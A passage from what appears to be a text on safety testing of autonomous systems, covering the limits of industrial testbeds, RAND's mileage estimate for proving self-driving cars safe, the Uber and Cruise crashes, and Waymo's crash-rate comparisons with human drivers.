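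Singh and colleagues warn that a testbed can't support claims beyond the hardware, software, workload and timing it was built to test. Suppose an attack fills a tank at 1,000 litres an hour when it has room for another 500 litres. The operators have half an hour before it overflows. At another plant, the same attack might fill the same space at 10,000 litres an hour, which leaves three minutes. An alarm that brings someone to the pump in ten minutes would prevent an overflow at the first plant but not at the second. The second plant may also have a mechanical float valve that closes by itself, in which case the attack wouldn't make the tank overflow.

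An attack that works on SWaT therefore shows that this type of attack can work somewhere. To learn whether it would work at a particular plant, the evaluator needs that plant's controllers, tank sizes, flow rates and interlocks. The second stage of testing suits this well because evaluators can run the plant's type of controller on a bench, connected to a simulation of its tanks.

### Self-driving cars

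Developers of self-driving cars have spent many years going through all of these stages, from simulators and closed tracks to public roads with a safety driver, and then with nobody at the wheel. Their experience shows how hard the last two stages are.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a car would have to drive to prove itself. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for clean runs, a fleet would need

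3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one death happened on the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Until there is evidence that a self-driving car is safe, road tests rely on the safety driver to prevent accidents. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was that the safety driver was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

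The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms. At about 43 miles per hour, the car covers 19 metres in that time. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency brake during automated driving as well. Having removed these automatic protections, it relied on the human operator's attention to prevent a crash.

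A researcher who keeps a hand on the emergency stop while watching a robot arm has the same job as that driver, and the job gets duller as the agent improves. Shorter shifts help the researcher stay alert. The evaluator can also stage a harmless fault now and then, measure how long the researcher takes to press the button, and use that delay in the stopping-distance formula. If the delay is two seconds, the arm has to run more slowly or have a fence around it.

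Removing the driver creates new problems. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually right after a crash, but a safe state has to take account of where people are.

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. At the human death rate in RAND's calculation, 56.7 million miles would produce only about 0.6 deaths, so even zero deaths would have been very weak evidence that the cars were less deadly than human drivers. Injuries are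 far more common, so injury rates can be compared much sooner.

Waymo employees wrote the study, and its figures for human drivers need correcting because people don't report every minor crash. But the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar conclusion from insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, finding 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. That is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer on the kinds of roads where they drive. There is no comparable evidence for household robots yet, partly because there are no official records of how often people create risks at home, such as by carrying a knife past a toddler.
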